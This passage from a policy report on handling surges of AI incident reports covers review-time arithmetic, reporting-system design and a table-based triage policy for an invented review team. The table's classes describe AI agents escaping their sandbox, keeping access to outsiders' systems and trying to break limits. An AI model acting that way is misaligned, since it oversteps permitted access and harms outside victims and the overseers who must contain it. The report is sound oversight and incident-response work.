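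Regulators could be overwhelmed too. If developers reported 20,000 incidents individually and officials spent half an hour on each, a regulator with the same 72 hours of review time a day as the invented team would need 139 days. Mandatory near-miss reports would add to this. Developers could instead file one report for each cause, giving the number of incidents and describing the worst ones separately. This would preserve most of the information and take far less time to read.

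Who receives the reports also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It found that systems rarely combine learning with punishment, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report voluntarily. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. Non-regulators tend to be less affected by this, and Wei and Heim consider NASA's aviation system the gold standard for voluntary reporting, partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines.

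A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member federal board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. Developers might trust such a board more than a regulator, but it would also have time for only a few cases. Outsiders with so little time would probably do more good by checking a developer's ranking of incidents and investigating a handful of them than by working through the queue.

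### A one-page surge policy

The tables below combine these rules for the invented team. The earlier examples did not specify what classes B and C contain, so their descriptions here are illustrative. "AI" means published AI incidents or experiments show the problem the rule addresses, but the rule itself may not have been tested. "Borrowed" means the rule comes from another field, and "judgement" means it is based on reasoning or the invented figures.

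| Class | First action | Time limit | Minimal review | Work that can wait | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an agent may still have access to an outsider's systems | Software pauses it and similar agents (AI) | Pause at once; a person checks within 1 hour; victims hear within 24 hours, or at once if they must act (judgement) | 1.5 hours (judgement) | Explaining why the model did it (AI) | Anyone on duty may stop it; only senior leaders may restart it (borrowed) |
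| B: an agent left its sandbox but reached no outsider | Check that it and similar agents have stopped (borrowed) | End of the working day (judgement) | Half an hour (judgement) | Cause and write-up, until a date the team can keep (borrowed) | The independent checker may raise it (judgement) |
| C: an agent tried to break a limit and failed | Software saves the log (borrowed) | End of the working day (judgement) | Six minutes (judgement) | Everything else; the team may close it unfinished in a lasting overload (borrowed) | Whoever reads the random sample may raise the whole class (judgement) |
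| D: one setting left many test accounts open | Fix the setting (AI) | End of the working day (judgement) | Two hours for the group, including a software check of every account (judgement) | Individual reviews (judgement) | Anyone may remove a case from the group (judgement) |

Some rules apply to every class:

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| The head of review or a deputy declares a crisis when a trigger fires, or records why not | Borrowed |
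| Permission to shorten reviews expires after seven days | Judgement |
| Reviewers judge what an agent did before reading its explanation | AI |
| Five hours a day go to a random sample of discarded reports | Borrowed |
| Owners start new runs only as fast as the team can review the cases | Borrowed |
| If A flags from a source stay unread past their limit, the source pauses | Judgement |
| The independent checker sees every case and may raise any of them | Judgement |

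Legal deadlines apply regardless of an incident's class, and any incident that meets one of the fixed triggers for catastrophic harm goes to a senior person immediately.

The policy uses all 72 of the team's daily hours. If the independent checker raises four B cases a day to full review, the team needs another six hours a day. These should come from the 25 hours for finishing A cases, because by then someone has already contained those cases and warned the victims. Over ten days, this would postpone 60 hours of A work. The restart checks would also take time, so a source waiting for them should stay paused until the team has hours available.

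The agencies recommend drills, and a team could use one to test this policy before a surge. The team would take a day's worth of old cases with known outcomes, hide the outcomes from the reviewers, and count how many of the A cases get a minimal review in time. It would need to repeat the drill with different cases, because if one set contained ten A cases and reviewers caught all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.
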